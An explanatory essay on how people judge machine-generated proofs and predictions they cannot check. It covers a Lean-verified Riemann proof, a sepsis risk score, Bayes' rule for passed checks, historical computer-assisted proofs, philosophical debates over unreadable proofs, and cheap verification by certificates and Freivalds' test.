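# How people decide whether to trust machine-generated proofs and predictions they cannot check

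## What does it take to trust an answer you cannot check?

Computers now produce mathematical proofs too long for anyone to read and predictions without reasons anyone could follow. Nobody can check these answers by reading them, yet people accept many of them. Research on how people decide which to trust, and how they should decide, draws on mathematical logic and computer science, where researchers build programs that check proofs. It also draws on statistics, psychology and philosophy, where an older question is when to believe another person, such as a surgeon whose advice a patient cannot check.

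On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude's attempts to write the argument out for people had run to more than 250,000 pages, according to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, so Alpöge released no paper, only 17 million lines of computer code. A day later, the people who maintain the code's programming language, Lean, and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although they had not read it from end to end.

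Doctors in many American hospitals face a smaller version of this problem when software from Epic Systems gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied four hospital systems where the software recalculated the score every 15 minutes. The model is proprietary and adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A score alone gives a doctor no argument to check for errors.

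### What stands in the way of checking

The Riemann proof is hard to check because of its length. Even at fifty pages of dense mathematics a day, which is fast, a reader would need almost fourteen years to finish its 250,000 pages. A human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis, which appeared at almost the same time, was only 940 pages long, and Torres (2026) notes in *No. 035* that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

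Often the text is short enough to check, but the reader lacks the skill. Most people cannot check a two-page argument in number theory any more than they can check the 17 million lines, though a reader with the right training might check the argument in an afternoon.

The doctor has a different problem, because the outcome will be known only later. In the four hospital systems, correct warnings came a median of roughly 2 to 10 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and a warning is meant to let the doctor act within those hours. More training would not let the doctor check the answer in advance.

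The remedy depends on why the reader cannot check the answer. If the answer is too long, a machine that reads quickly can check it. If the reader lacks the skill, a more skilled person can check it, though the reader then has to trust that person. Neither can check a prediction before the event happens.

### Proofs, predictions and opaque systems

A proof starts from assumptions mathematicians accept and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from what came before. Proofs written for people leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in, but the author of a formal proof writes every step in an exact language, so that each one can be checked by applying a fixed rule. Hales (2026) remarks in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a person could in principle do the checking by hand, but there are so many steps that it is a job for a computer.

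A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, and Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says the main reason to choose it is its library, Mathlib. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, any of which can be used in a new proof. Formalization, which means turning an ordinary proof into a formal one, used to be slow human work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, much faster than anyone could read them.

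A prediction is an answer about a case whose true answer the user does not yet know, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis. It is often a probability or a score. There are two common ways to find out how good a system's predictions are. One is to measure how often it is right on a test dataset, a collection of cases with known answers that the developers keep out of its training. The other is to check its track record, the scored history of its answers to questions that were still open when it answered.

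A system is opaque when its users cannot follow how it reaches an answer. Claude is opaque in this sense. The proof it helped to find is not opaque in the same way, because anyone with the training can work out what any of its 17 million lines does, though no person can follow the whole proof from beginning to end.

### Trust, use and understanding

People trust an answer when they treat it as right, in belief or in action, without having checked it themselves and without a later step that would catch a mistake. A doctor who orders antibiotics on the basis of a high sepsis score alone has trusted the score. If the doctor instead responds to the score by examining the patient, they have used it without yet trusting it, because the examination will settle what to believe.

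This explains how a fairly weak source can still be useful. Wong and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases, and found that between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the hospital system. That is too few to conclude that a flagged patient has sepsis, but it may well be enough to justify checking on them.

People can also trust a proof without understanding it. Torres writes that the checks on the Riemann code establish that it proves the statement but do not explain the proof. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) combines two complaints that are better taken separately. The first is that no human being can claim to understand the proof or to be responsible for it, which remains a serious objection even though the theorem is true. The second is that no mathematician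 can confirm the proof "with full certainty". Only the second concerns trust, and it sets a standard that ordinary papers do not meet either, since referees sometimes miss errors.

### Evidence about the output and evidence about its source

Evidence for an answer comes either from examining the output or from what we know about its source, the person or machine that produced it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) mentions both kinds. Claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong, but this one came from a serious number theorist, which is evidence about the source. It was also written as code that a computer can check, which gives readers a way to get evidence about the output.

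Alpöge announced the proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) reports that the timing led outsiders to suspect a commercial motive. Such a suspicion is a fair reason to discount someone's word, but it doesn't affect whether a proof checker accepts the code.

Credentials can also mislead people into doubting a correct answer. The Ramanujan Challenge, held in the summer of 2026, invited anyone to use AI to try ten research-level problems in number theory. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one correct solution came from a person with no higher education in mathematics and was simpler than the organisers' own. Ranking the 228 submissions by their senders' qualifications would have put that one near the bottom.

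Evidence about the output is usually stronger than evidence about its source, but relying on it still requires trusting a source. Someone who believes the Riemann proof because a program accepted it is trusting the program instead of Alpöge and Claude. This is an improvement if the program is simpler than the system whose work it checks, because less can go wrong in it.

### Three routes to trust

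People who cannot verify an answer themselves can have it checked, test the system on cases with known answers, or look at the system's past results.

Checking an answer requires an output that contains something to check and a rule for what counts as correct. A sepsis score contains nothing to check. Research software often lacks the necessary material too. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% with the random seeds or logs that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. Where checking is possible, some methods are stronger than others. Sorani and colleagues rank a numerical trial of a formula lowest, a symbolic calculation by computer algebra software above it, and a formal proof highest. Even with a formal proof, a person still has to inspect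 the definitions, the axioms and the statement of the problem. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, points out that a proof assistant's kernel, the small part that accepts or rejects each proof, can establish a proposition without establishing that it expresses the intended problem.

The main attraction of testing is that it works on opaque systems. It gives evidence only about the system that produced an answer, and that evidence applies to a new case only to the extent that the case resembles those in the test. The test answers must also be new to the system, so the organisers of the Ramanujan Challenge built it from eight results they had proved but never published, plus two open conjectures.

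Past results help people decide whether to trust a system only if the outcomes eventually become known and someone counts the failures along with the successes. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a careful test. The researchers chose in advance 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selecting them for interest and difficulty, allowed $300 per problem, and had every solution formally verified. Looser records are harder to interpret. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes an AI-driven screening of 700 Erdős conjectures listed as open, of which the researchers classed 13 as addressed. For eight of those, the system had found a solution already in the literature, so a success rate of 13 in 700 would combine new proofs with existing ones. The results also have to come from the same system. Epic replaced its first sepsis model in 2022 with a different type of model, so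 the old model's results are poor evidence about the new one.

### How much one passed check is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how far a passed check should move anyone. Suppose that 10% of claimed proofs are right. This is the base rate, the probability before any checking. Suppose also that a check passes 99% of the right proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. The second figure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a check lets through. With $p$ for the base rate, $s$ for the pass rate of right proofs and $f$ for the false acceptance rate, the rule reads:

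$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.10} \approx 0.52$$

If a check is run on 1,000 claimed proofs, of which 100 are right and 900 wrong, it might pass 99 of the right ones and 90 of the wrong ones. A proof that passes is then only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. How much a second check helps depends on how many of those 90 wrong proofs it catches.

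| Checks passed | Right proofs left | Wrong proofs left | Chance that a remaining proof is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| Two, with independent errors | 98 | 9 | 92% |
| Two, where the second catches half of what the first missed | 98 | 45 | 69% |
| Two, where the second misses everything the first missed | 98 | 90 | 52% |

How much you should trust an answer you cannot check depends largely on how often such answers are correct (the base rate), how often the checks accept a wrong answer (the false acceptance rate), and how independent the checks are of one another. This is true whether the evidence is a proof checker's verdict, a test score or a record of past forecasts.

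A check's false acceptance rate, the share of wrong proofs it passes, matters much more than the share of right proofs it rejects. If the check in the example passed only 80% of right proofs, a proof that passed once would still have a 47% chance of being right. If it instead passed 1% of wrong proofs rather than 10%, that chance would be 92%, the same as after two independent passes of the original check. Published figures with similar names often measure something else. Sorani and colleagues report 7.1% false positives for AI models that graded written proofs without further help, but that is a share of all verdicts, including those on correct proofs. Human reviewers had sorted the proofs into correct, partial and seriously flawed, and the most common verdict covered 39.4% of them, so between 21% and 39% were correct. The graders' false acceptance rate was therefore roughly 9% to 12%, close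 to the 10% in the example.

Base rates vary widely with the source of a claim. A proof that passes the original check once has a 9% chance of being right if the base rate is 1%, and a 91% chance if it is 50%. For strangers' proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, the base rate is near or below 1%. It is much higher for the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. There had been three retractions by mid-November, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), though more errors may turn up. The same arithmetic applies to the sepsis alarms. At the University of Michigan, about 4% of the hospital stays in the analysis involved sepsis, and the alarm flagged 60% of those and 17% of the others. Because the others were so numerous, only 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

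Independence is the hardest of these to establish. Several programs checked the Riemann proof, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, argues that it could be wrong only if all of them had failed. Their agreement is very strong evidence if their failures would be unrelated. Huxiu reports that Claude, which helped to find the proof, also wrote one of the checkers, so a blind spot of Claude's could have affected both. The risk is small here because third parties had written other checkers in different programming languages, and Claude's checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. But every checker would have missed a mistake in the statement of the theorem, so adding more would not have helped. Testing has the same problem when the test answers have leaked into the training data. Similarly, if two doctors agree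 because both have seen the same score, the second opinion adds no independent evidence.

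## Can a proof that nobody can read be a reason to believe a theorem?

Mathematicians first faced this question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four color theorem. The theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two countries that share a stretch of border have the same color. People had been trying to prove it since 1852, but the solution disappointed many mathematicians. Appel and Haken described those who had not followed the work as "rather dismayed" by its use of computers.

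### The four color theorem

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps need five colors, one of them must have the fewest countries, and they set out to show that no such smallest map exists. They listed configurations, which are small clusters of neighboring countries, and proved that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They also proved that any map that needs five colors and contains one of these configurations can be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five colors, which contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest.

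They showed by hand that the smallest map must contain a configuration from the list. In the maps that matter, exactly three countries meet at every corner. Give each country a charge equal to six minus the number of its neighbors. If the area outside the map counts as a country too, the charges always add up to 12:

$$\sum_{\text{all countries}} (6 - \text{number of neighbors}) = 12$$

Moving charge between countries leaves the total at 12, so some country always ends up with a positive charge. Appel and Haken chose rules for moving the charge and then checked that the neighborhood of every country that could end up positive contained a configuration from the list. Paulson (2023) writes in *When is a computer proof a proof?* that this meant examining about ten thousand neighborhoods, and that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of the work.

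The computer had to show that every configuration on the list leads to a smaller map. Sources differ on the number of configurations, probably because Appel and Haken shortened the list between versions. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, gives 1,834, Paulson gives 1,936, and Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, gives 1,478. The calculation took over a month, according to Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*. Haken said in 1978 that the computer could have printed the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?", as quoted by Gamburd (2026) in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*.

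Critics of the four color theorem's proof worried about errors in the code. Paulson points out that nobody seemed to worry about errors in the ten thousand neighborhoods checked by hand, although people also make mistakes in long, repetitive checks. Lipton (2009), in *the four color theorem*, says that a number of the proof's details were wrong and needed fixing. Granville finds the overall plan convincing but the execution much less so, because the computer algorithm had 487 steps and was poorly documented.

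In 1996 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof on the same plan. It had 633 configurations, and its algorithm had only 32 steps, which Granville thinks a strong mathematician in the area could work through in a day or two. He says no serious mathematician doubted the theorem after this proof appeared. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in the proof assistant Coq. Any error would now have to lie in general-purpose software and hardware, where a bug is more likely to be found because people also use them for other proofs.

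### The Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales had more trouble with his referees. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal balls is denser than the pyramid greengrocers use to stack oranges. That pyramid fills about 74% of the space. Like Appel and Haken, Hales showed that any counterexample would lead to one of a finite list of arrangements, then used a computer to rule them all out.

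He submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Granville (2023) writes in *Proof in the Time of Machines* that a dozen referees worked on it for four years and reported only that they were "99% confident". Jeffrey Lagarias, whom Granville quotes, wrote that the many specific assertions the reviewers checked had all proved essentially correct, but that the nature of the proof made it hard for humans to check every step reliably. The 99% described how sure the referees felt, and nobody had measured how often referees who feel that sure are right.

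As a compromise, the *Annals* published a shortened version of Hales's argument in 2005 without fully confirming the computer part, and *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the details the following year. The *Annals* also adopted a policy for later computer-assisted proofs. Referees check the human part, which reduces the problem to a calculation, in the usual way. They need not check the calculation line by line, but they look at what the authors did to prevent errors, such as repeating calculations and writing code that an interested person could follow.

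Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he led a project to write a formal proof in two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle. The team finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years, and published the result in 2017. The formal proof removed the doubt that four years of refereeing had left, because fatigue does not affect a machine's checking. It did not make the argument any easier to follow, and Granville notes that a reader still has to take a lot on trust.

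### Is running a program an experiment?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that anyone who accepts the four color theorem has to change what they mean by a proof. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can read and follow it from beginning to end.
2. Nobody can survey the computer's part of the four color proof.
3. People therefore believe that part because a computer reported success, and this is a good reason only if carefully written programs reliably output true claims.
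4. Whether programs are reliable is a question about how machines behave, which only experience can answer.
5. So knowledge of the theorem rests partly on experience, as it would if it came from an experiment.

In philosophers' terms, the theorem is known a posteriori (from experience) rather than a priori (by reason alone). The lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind* quote Tymoczko as saying that our knowledge of it "must be qualified by the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program".

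Tymoczko thought that mathematicians knew the theorem was true, just as physicists know the results of careful experiments. So even if he was right, an unreadable proof can be an excellent reason to believe a theorem. His argument counts against the idea that mathematics is free of errors caused by faulty equipment.

Paulson denies that relying on machines makes mathematics empirical. Extensive calculations suggest that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians don't accept them as a proof because they cover only a sample of cases. The four color calculation covers every case on its list. This difference is real, but it doesn't answer Tymoczko, who worried about whether the computer had carried out the calculation correctly. That worry applies whether a calculation covers all the cases or only some.

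### Long human proofs

A more damaging reply is that many ordinary proofs are not surveyable either. Paulson observes that doing mathematics today means trusting tens of thousands of pages of other people's work. Granville, a number theorist, describes refereeing a 104-page paper that built on several hundred pages of other recent research. It took him weeks, even though he is an expert and did not feel he had to check every detail. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the work of many mathematicians, is even harder to survey. Michael Aschbacher, one of its senior contributors, has said that he did not always believe the proof was complete.

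Lipton believes Appel and Haken, although he writes that he has no first-hand knowledge of whether their proof is correct. He knows Appel's son, who told him about helping with the programming, and he admires Haken for saying that earlier mathematicians had done 80% of the work. "Someone like that deserves to be right," he concludes. Both reasons concern the source of the proof, and they are rather weak evidence, since modest people also make mistakes.

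If long human proofs depend on memory and on other people's word, then the four color theorem is not a special case. Tymoczko could still be right to call such knowledge empirical, and Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued in 1980 that mathematics had always been partly empirical. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how a person can rely on memory or a machine and still know something by reason alone.

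### Burge's defense of the computer

The philosopher Tyler Burge offered an explanation in 1998. He distinguishes justification, which requires a person to be able to cite good reasons for a belief, from entitlement, which does not. A review of his essay collection *Cognition through Understanding* calls this distinction the basis for most of the book's arguments.

Suppose a mathematician halfway through a proof remembers having already proved a lemma, a smaller result that the proof needs. In Burge's view, she is entitled to use the lemma without first testing her memory, and her support for it is the reasoning she remembers, not a claim that her memory is reliable. If such a claim were needed, Duede and Davey remark, mathematical papers would have to be full of claims about their authors' memories. The entitlement is defeasible, which means that she loses it if she learns that her memory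 has been faulty.

Burge treats Appel and Haken's computer in the same way. It did what they would have done themselves, only faster, so they could accept its output by default unless they had reason to think it was malfunctioning. A thermometer is different because it doesn't do its reader's reasoning. If this is right, Tymoczko's third step fails, because the reliability of programs is not one of the reasons for believing the theorem, even though unreliability would undermine that belief.

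An obvious objection is that Appel and Haken did test their program, and would have been foolish not to. Duede and Davey reply that the tests established that the machine could do Appel and Haken's reasoning for them, and that the reasoning itself was then the ground for believing the theorem. This may correctly describe the kind of knowledge Appel and Haken had, but it is poor practical advice about new software. Granville cites an estimate that commercial programs have about one bug per hundred lines, and that very careful work reduces this to perhaps one per ten thousand. Anyone who knows those figures has a reason to doubt an untested program.

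Burge's argument also applies only to people who understand the program. Duede and Davey call a program mathematically transparent if its users could in principle say at any moment what it is doing, for example that it is checking configuration 734. The 1976 program was transparent to Appel and Haken, but much less so to readers who faced 487 steps and poor documentation, and who mostly took the authors' word for it. The 1996 version had 32 steps, which gave other mathematicians a chance to understand the program themselves.

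Duede and Davey extend the argument to modern AI by imagining a neural network that has never made a mistake in judging whether a map is four-colorable. The network reports that all 1,834 of Appel and Haken's cases are fine. Nobody knows how it reached that answer, so nobody can say that it did their reasoning for them. Its record is a strong reason to believe the answer, but in their view that record does not provide mathematical knowledge. They say the same of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow, an example they take from Burge.

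The situation changes if the AI also writes a formal proof and a transparent program checks it. The checker does what a patient person would do, so its verdict can give a priori knowledge of the theorem, even if the AI is opaque and no person could ever read the proof. This describes the Riemann proof well, because Claude is opaque but a program that applies fixed rules to each line of the code need not be. On this view, someone who understands the checker can know by reason alone that the code proves its stated theorem.

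Burge and Tymoczko both think that a properly run program can be a good enough reason to believe a theorem, and both would withdraw that judgment if they learned that the program or the machine had gone wrong. They disagree about what kind of knowledge the program provides, but settling that disagreement would not change the probability that the theorem is true.

### Proof as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) gave a different account of why people believe theorems. They described a proof as a message that a mathematician first explains to colleagues and, if they find it believable, writes up and circulates as a draft. Referees read it, and then the rest of the field. Readers restate the theorem in their own terms, generalize it and use it in other proofs. On this account, confidence grows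 gradually throughout the process, and the written proof contributes little on its own.

Part of their evidence was that readable proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four color theorem in 1879, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results in topology. They exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion shifted toward the Americans only when a third group reached their result by a different proof.

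De Millo and colleagues were mainly attacking program verification, the attempt to prove formally that software meets its specification. They argued that because such proofs are long and dull, nobody would read them or pass them on, and people could only believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They predicted that the message would never appear for real software.

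The prediction was wrong. Xavier Leroy later built a formally verified compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, and proof assistants have since accepted mathematical proofs millions of lines long. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*. He credited it with some excellent observations but said it drew the wrong conclusions because it presented the most naive supporters of verification as the only alternative to ignoring verification.

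De Millo and colleagues also overlooked that people can read the program that checks a proof, instead of reading the proof or believing it blindly. A checker can be small enough for people to explain to colleagues, criticize and rewrite from scratch, and one checker can serve for thousands of proofs. People can therefore apply much of the social process they described to the checker. But one of their objections still stands, which is that no formal method can establish that a specification, or the statement of a theorem, matches what people meant.

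### Repairing a broken proof

Granville compares community checking with machine checking, starting with the community's failures. In the early 2000s Daniel Biss published topology papers in top journals, including the *Annals*, and a mistake in one proposition invalidated a main result. Nikolai Mnev noticed the mistake and told Biss and other experts privately, but did not make it public for four years. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading mathematician who took 15 years to acknowledge an error of his own, said that people hardly ever check "a technical argument by a trusted author" in detail if it looks like arguments they already know to be correct.

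According to Granville, people usually find errors in published results by using them and getting an answer that looks wrong. He found an error in an unpublished result this way. In 2003 Dan Goldston and Cem Yildirim announced a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers, and experts believed it although the two had only sketched some technical lemmas. Granville and Kannan Soundararajan built on their method and, to their surprise, almost proved the twin prime conjecture, a famous open problem. They became suspicious, went back through the argument and found that one of the lemmas was false.

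Mathematicians are much better at repairing proofs than these cases suggest. Goldston and Yildirim found a correct version with János Pintz, and it led to some of the best results in the field. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993 that turned out to have a gap, which he closed with Richard Taylor. Granville calls such proofs robust, because experts who understand the plan can usually find a way around a broken step. Formal proofs are more fragile, because a single error puts much else in doubt and nobody can read enough of the details to tell how much.

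This is a fair worry about the Riemann proof. If someone found that it depended on a bug in Lean, no mathematician could tell from its plan whether the theorem was still likely to be true. But this matters only if the proof contains an error, and formal checking makes errors far less likely than refereeing does. An AI system might also be able to replace the faulty part, which Granville had little reason to expect in 2023. He proposed having different programs on different hardware check the same proof.

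### The dispute of 2026

Gamburd, a mathematician, thinks neither Appel and Haken's proof nor Hales's was a turning point, because each had a strategy that one person could explain to another and left only the tedious part to the machine. He sees more of a turning point in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. That proof consists of 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean code, and when Gamburd wrote about it soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have read it all. A person could presumably read the 166 pages, but Gamburd predicted that proofs no one could read in a lifetime would follow, because training rewards an AI for passing the proof checker and not for being understood.

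The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that part of a proof's purpose is to be understood. A proof gives readers a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, because in principle they can check the proof themselves. To do that, they have to be able to understand and share its ideas. De Toffoli and Duede accept that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. The standard explanation for why such proofs still work is that someone could in principle turn them into formal ones, which is why many people regard formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the flood of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal.

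Duede and Davey hold that a transparent checker can give us knowledge of a theorem whose proof nobody can read. Duede also writes, with De Toffoli, that intelligibility and shareability "have been needed" for proofs to justify mathematical beliefs. The two claims are compatible if the second is about history. Until recently, the only practical way to check a complicated argument was for people to understand it, so an unintelligible proof justified nothing. Now people can also use a checker. If De Toffoli and Duede mean that intelligibility is still necessary for justified belief, they need a further argument, because anyone who runs a checker on the Riemann code has a reason to believe the theorem without relying on Alpöge's word.

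Their view is more convincing as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof besides a guarantee of truth. The opposing view is that a checked proof settles whether the theorem is true, and that explaining it is a separate task. The maintainers of Lean and Mathlib accepted the first part of this view when they vouched for the Riemann proof. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, also says that the correctness of a formally verified proof no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence, but he thinks work remains after verification.

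### Digesting a proof

The mathematician Terence Tao divides solving a problem into stages. Someone must generate a proof, someone or something must verify it, and then someone must explain it clearly. Other mathematicians must then digest it, which means understanding the result, accepting it and building it into their own work. In the last and slowest stage, the field finds the right version of the theorem and its proof and puts them into textbooks.

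AI has greatly accelerated generation and verification, but digestion depends on people. Tao calls the resulting backlog "proof indigestion". By August 2026, a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems had dozens of AI-generated proofs. Experts had not volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some people who submitted proofs said they were not qualified to judge them. Formal verification could clear much of that backlog, but people would still have to explain the proofs.

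Better writing by AI would not entirely solve this either. In a human proof, an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark shows where the author struggled, so readers know where to slow down. Tao warns that a highly polished proof may present hard and routine steps as if they were equally easy. Experienced mathematicians often sense whether an argument "smells" right before they check it, partly from whether it has a clear strategy for overcoming the main difficulty. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) call some AI proofs "odorless". Such a proof may pass every formal test and still teach its readers very little.

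Tao proposes a strict rule that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if it has passed formal verification. "Incomplete" here means that there is work left to do, not that the theorem may be false, so someone can accept Tao's rule and still be almost certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

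Understanding a proof can nevertheless be evidence that the theorem is true, because it lets people repair the proof, connect it with other results and notice when a consequence looks wrong, as Granville and Soundararajan did. That evidence is essential when a proof can be checked only by other people reading it. It adds much less once a reliable program has checked every step, though people who understand a theorem can still more easily notice that its formal statement is not the one they wanted.

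Mathematicians have been sure of the four color theorem for decades without fully understanding it. Thomas, who helped to simplify the proof in 1996, wrote two years later in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem was "not yet fully understood". Cook, writing fifty years after Appel and Haken's proof, says that everyone is satisfied that the theorem is true, but that no proof has ever let a human reader see why four colors are enough.

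## When can a hard answer be checked with little effort?

In 1976, anyone who doubted the computer's part of the four color proof had to repeat the calculation, but many hard answers are much easier to check. Suppose someone asks whether 8,633 is prime. A person who divides it by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes won't find a factor until the 24th prime, 89, but someone who is told that 8,633 = 89 × 97 can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. For a number hundreds of digits long, a computer can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, but finding them can take thousands of years of processor time.

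A number's two factors are a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easier to check than to find. Anyone who can multiply can check the factors, whether they came from a mathematician, an opaque AI system or a lucky guess.

### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026 Alpöge, who published the Riemann proof four months later, announced on social media that the Jacobian conjecture was false. The conjecture goes back to a 1939 question about polynomial maps. These maps turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, the map never sends two neighboring points to the same place. The conjecture said that another polynomial map could then reverse the whole map, so no two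 points could end up in the same place, however far apart they were.

Alpöge found a counterexample with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. With $u$ as shorthand for $1+xy$, it sends the point $(x, y, z)$ to the point with these three coordinates:

$$\begin{aligned} f_1 &= u^3 z + u(3u+1)\,y^2 \\ f_2 &= y + 3u^2 xz + 3(3u+1)\,xy^2 \\ f_3 &= x\,(2 - 3xy - x^2 z) \end{aligned}$$

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points, $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}2)$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}2)$, to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Only fractions are needed to check this. At the second point $xy = -\tfrac32$, so $u$ and $3u+1$ both equal $-\tfrac12$, and the formulas give:

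$$f_1 = -\tfrac{13}{16} + \tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14, \qquad f_2 = -\tfrac{12}{8} + \tfrac{39}{8} - \tfrac{27}{8} = 0, \qquad f_3 = 2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}2 = 0$$

The determinant takes longer to work out, but the calculation is routine. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the example in the proof assistant Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Their entry is dated July 20, which they also give as the date of the announcement.

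Finding the map was far harder than checking it. Tao explains why in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The formulas have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and about 1,300 of its coefficients had to cancel. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the example.

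Mathematicians could also confirm the counterexample before they understood where it came from. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, writes that he had worked on the problem since 1985 and that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map. By September he had derived essentially the same map by hand, making the simplest choice at each step. But he had Alpöge's third formula to guide him, so his derivation doesn't show that people would soon have found the example without AI.

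A counterexample is a good certificate because the conjecture was about all polynomial maps, so one exception refutes it. If the conjecture had been true, no list of points could have proved it, and a proof might have been very long. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) notes that the question is still open in two dimensions.

### Freivalds' test

Random choices can make checking cheap even when an answer comes without a certificate. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose someone claims that $AB = C$ for these three:

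$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each entry of a product combines a row of $A$ with a column of $B$. The top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, as claimed. The bottom right entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, so $C$ is wrong.

Freivalds' test can reveal the error without computing $AB$. The checker tosses a coin for each entry of a column $r$, writing 0 or 1, and then compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is right, the two always agree. Suppose both tosses give 1:

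$$Br = \begin{pmatrix} 5+6 \\ 7+8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 15 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A(Br) = \begin{pmatrix} 11+30 \\ 33+60 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 41 \\ 93 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Cr = \begin{pmatrix} 19+22 \\ 43+51 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 41 \\ 94 \end{pmatrix}$$

The second entries differ, so $C$ cannot be the product. The other tosses work out as follows:

| Random column $r$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Result |
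|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | $C$ passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | $C$ passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | $C$ fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | $C$ fails |

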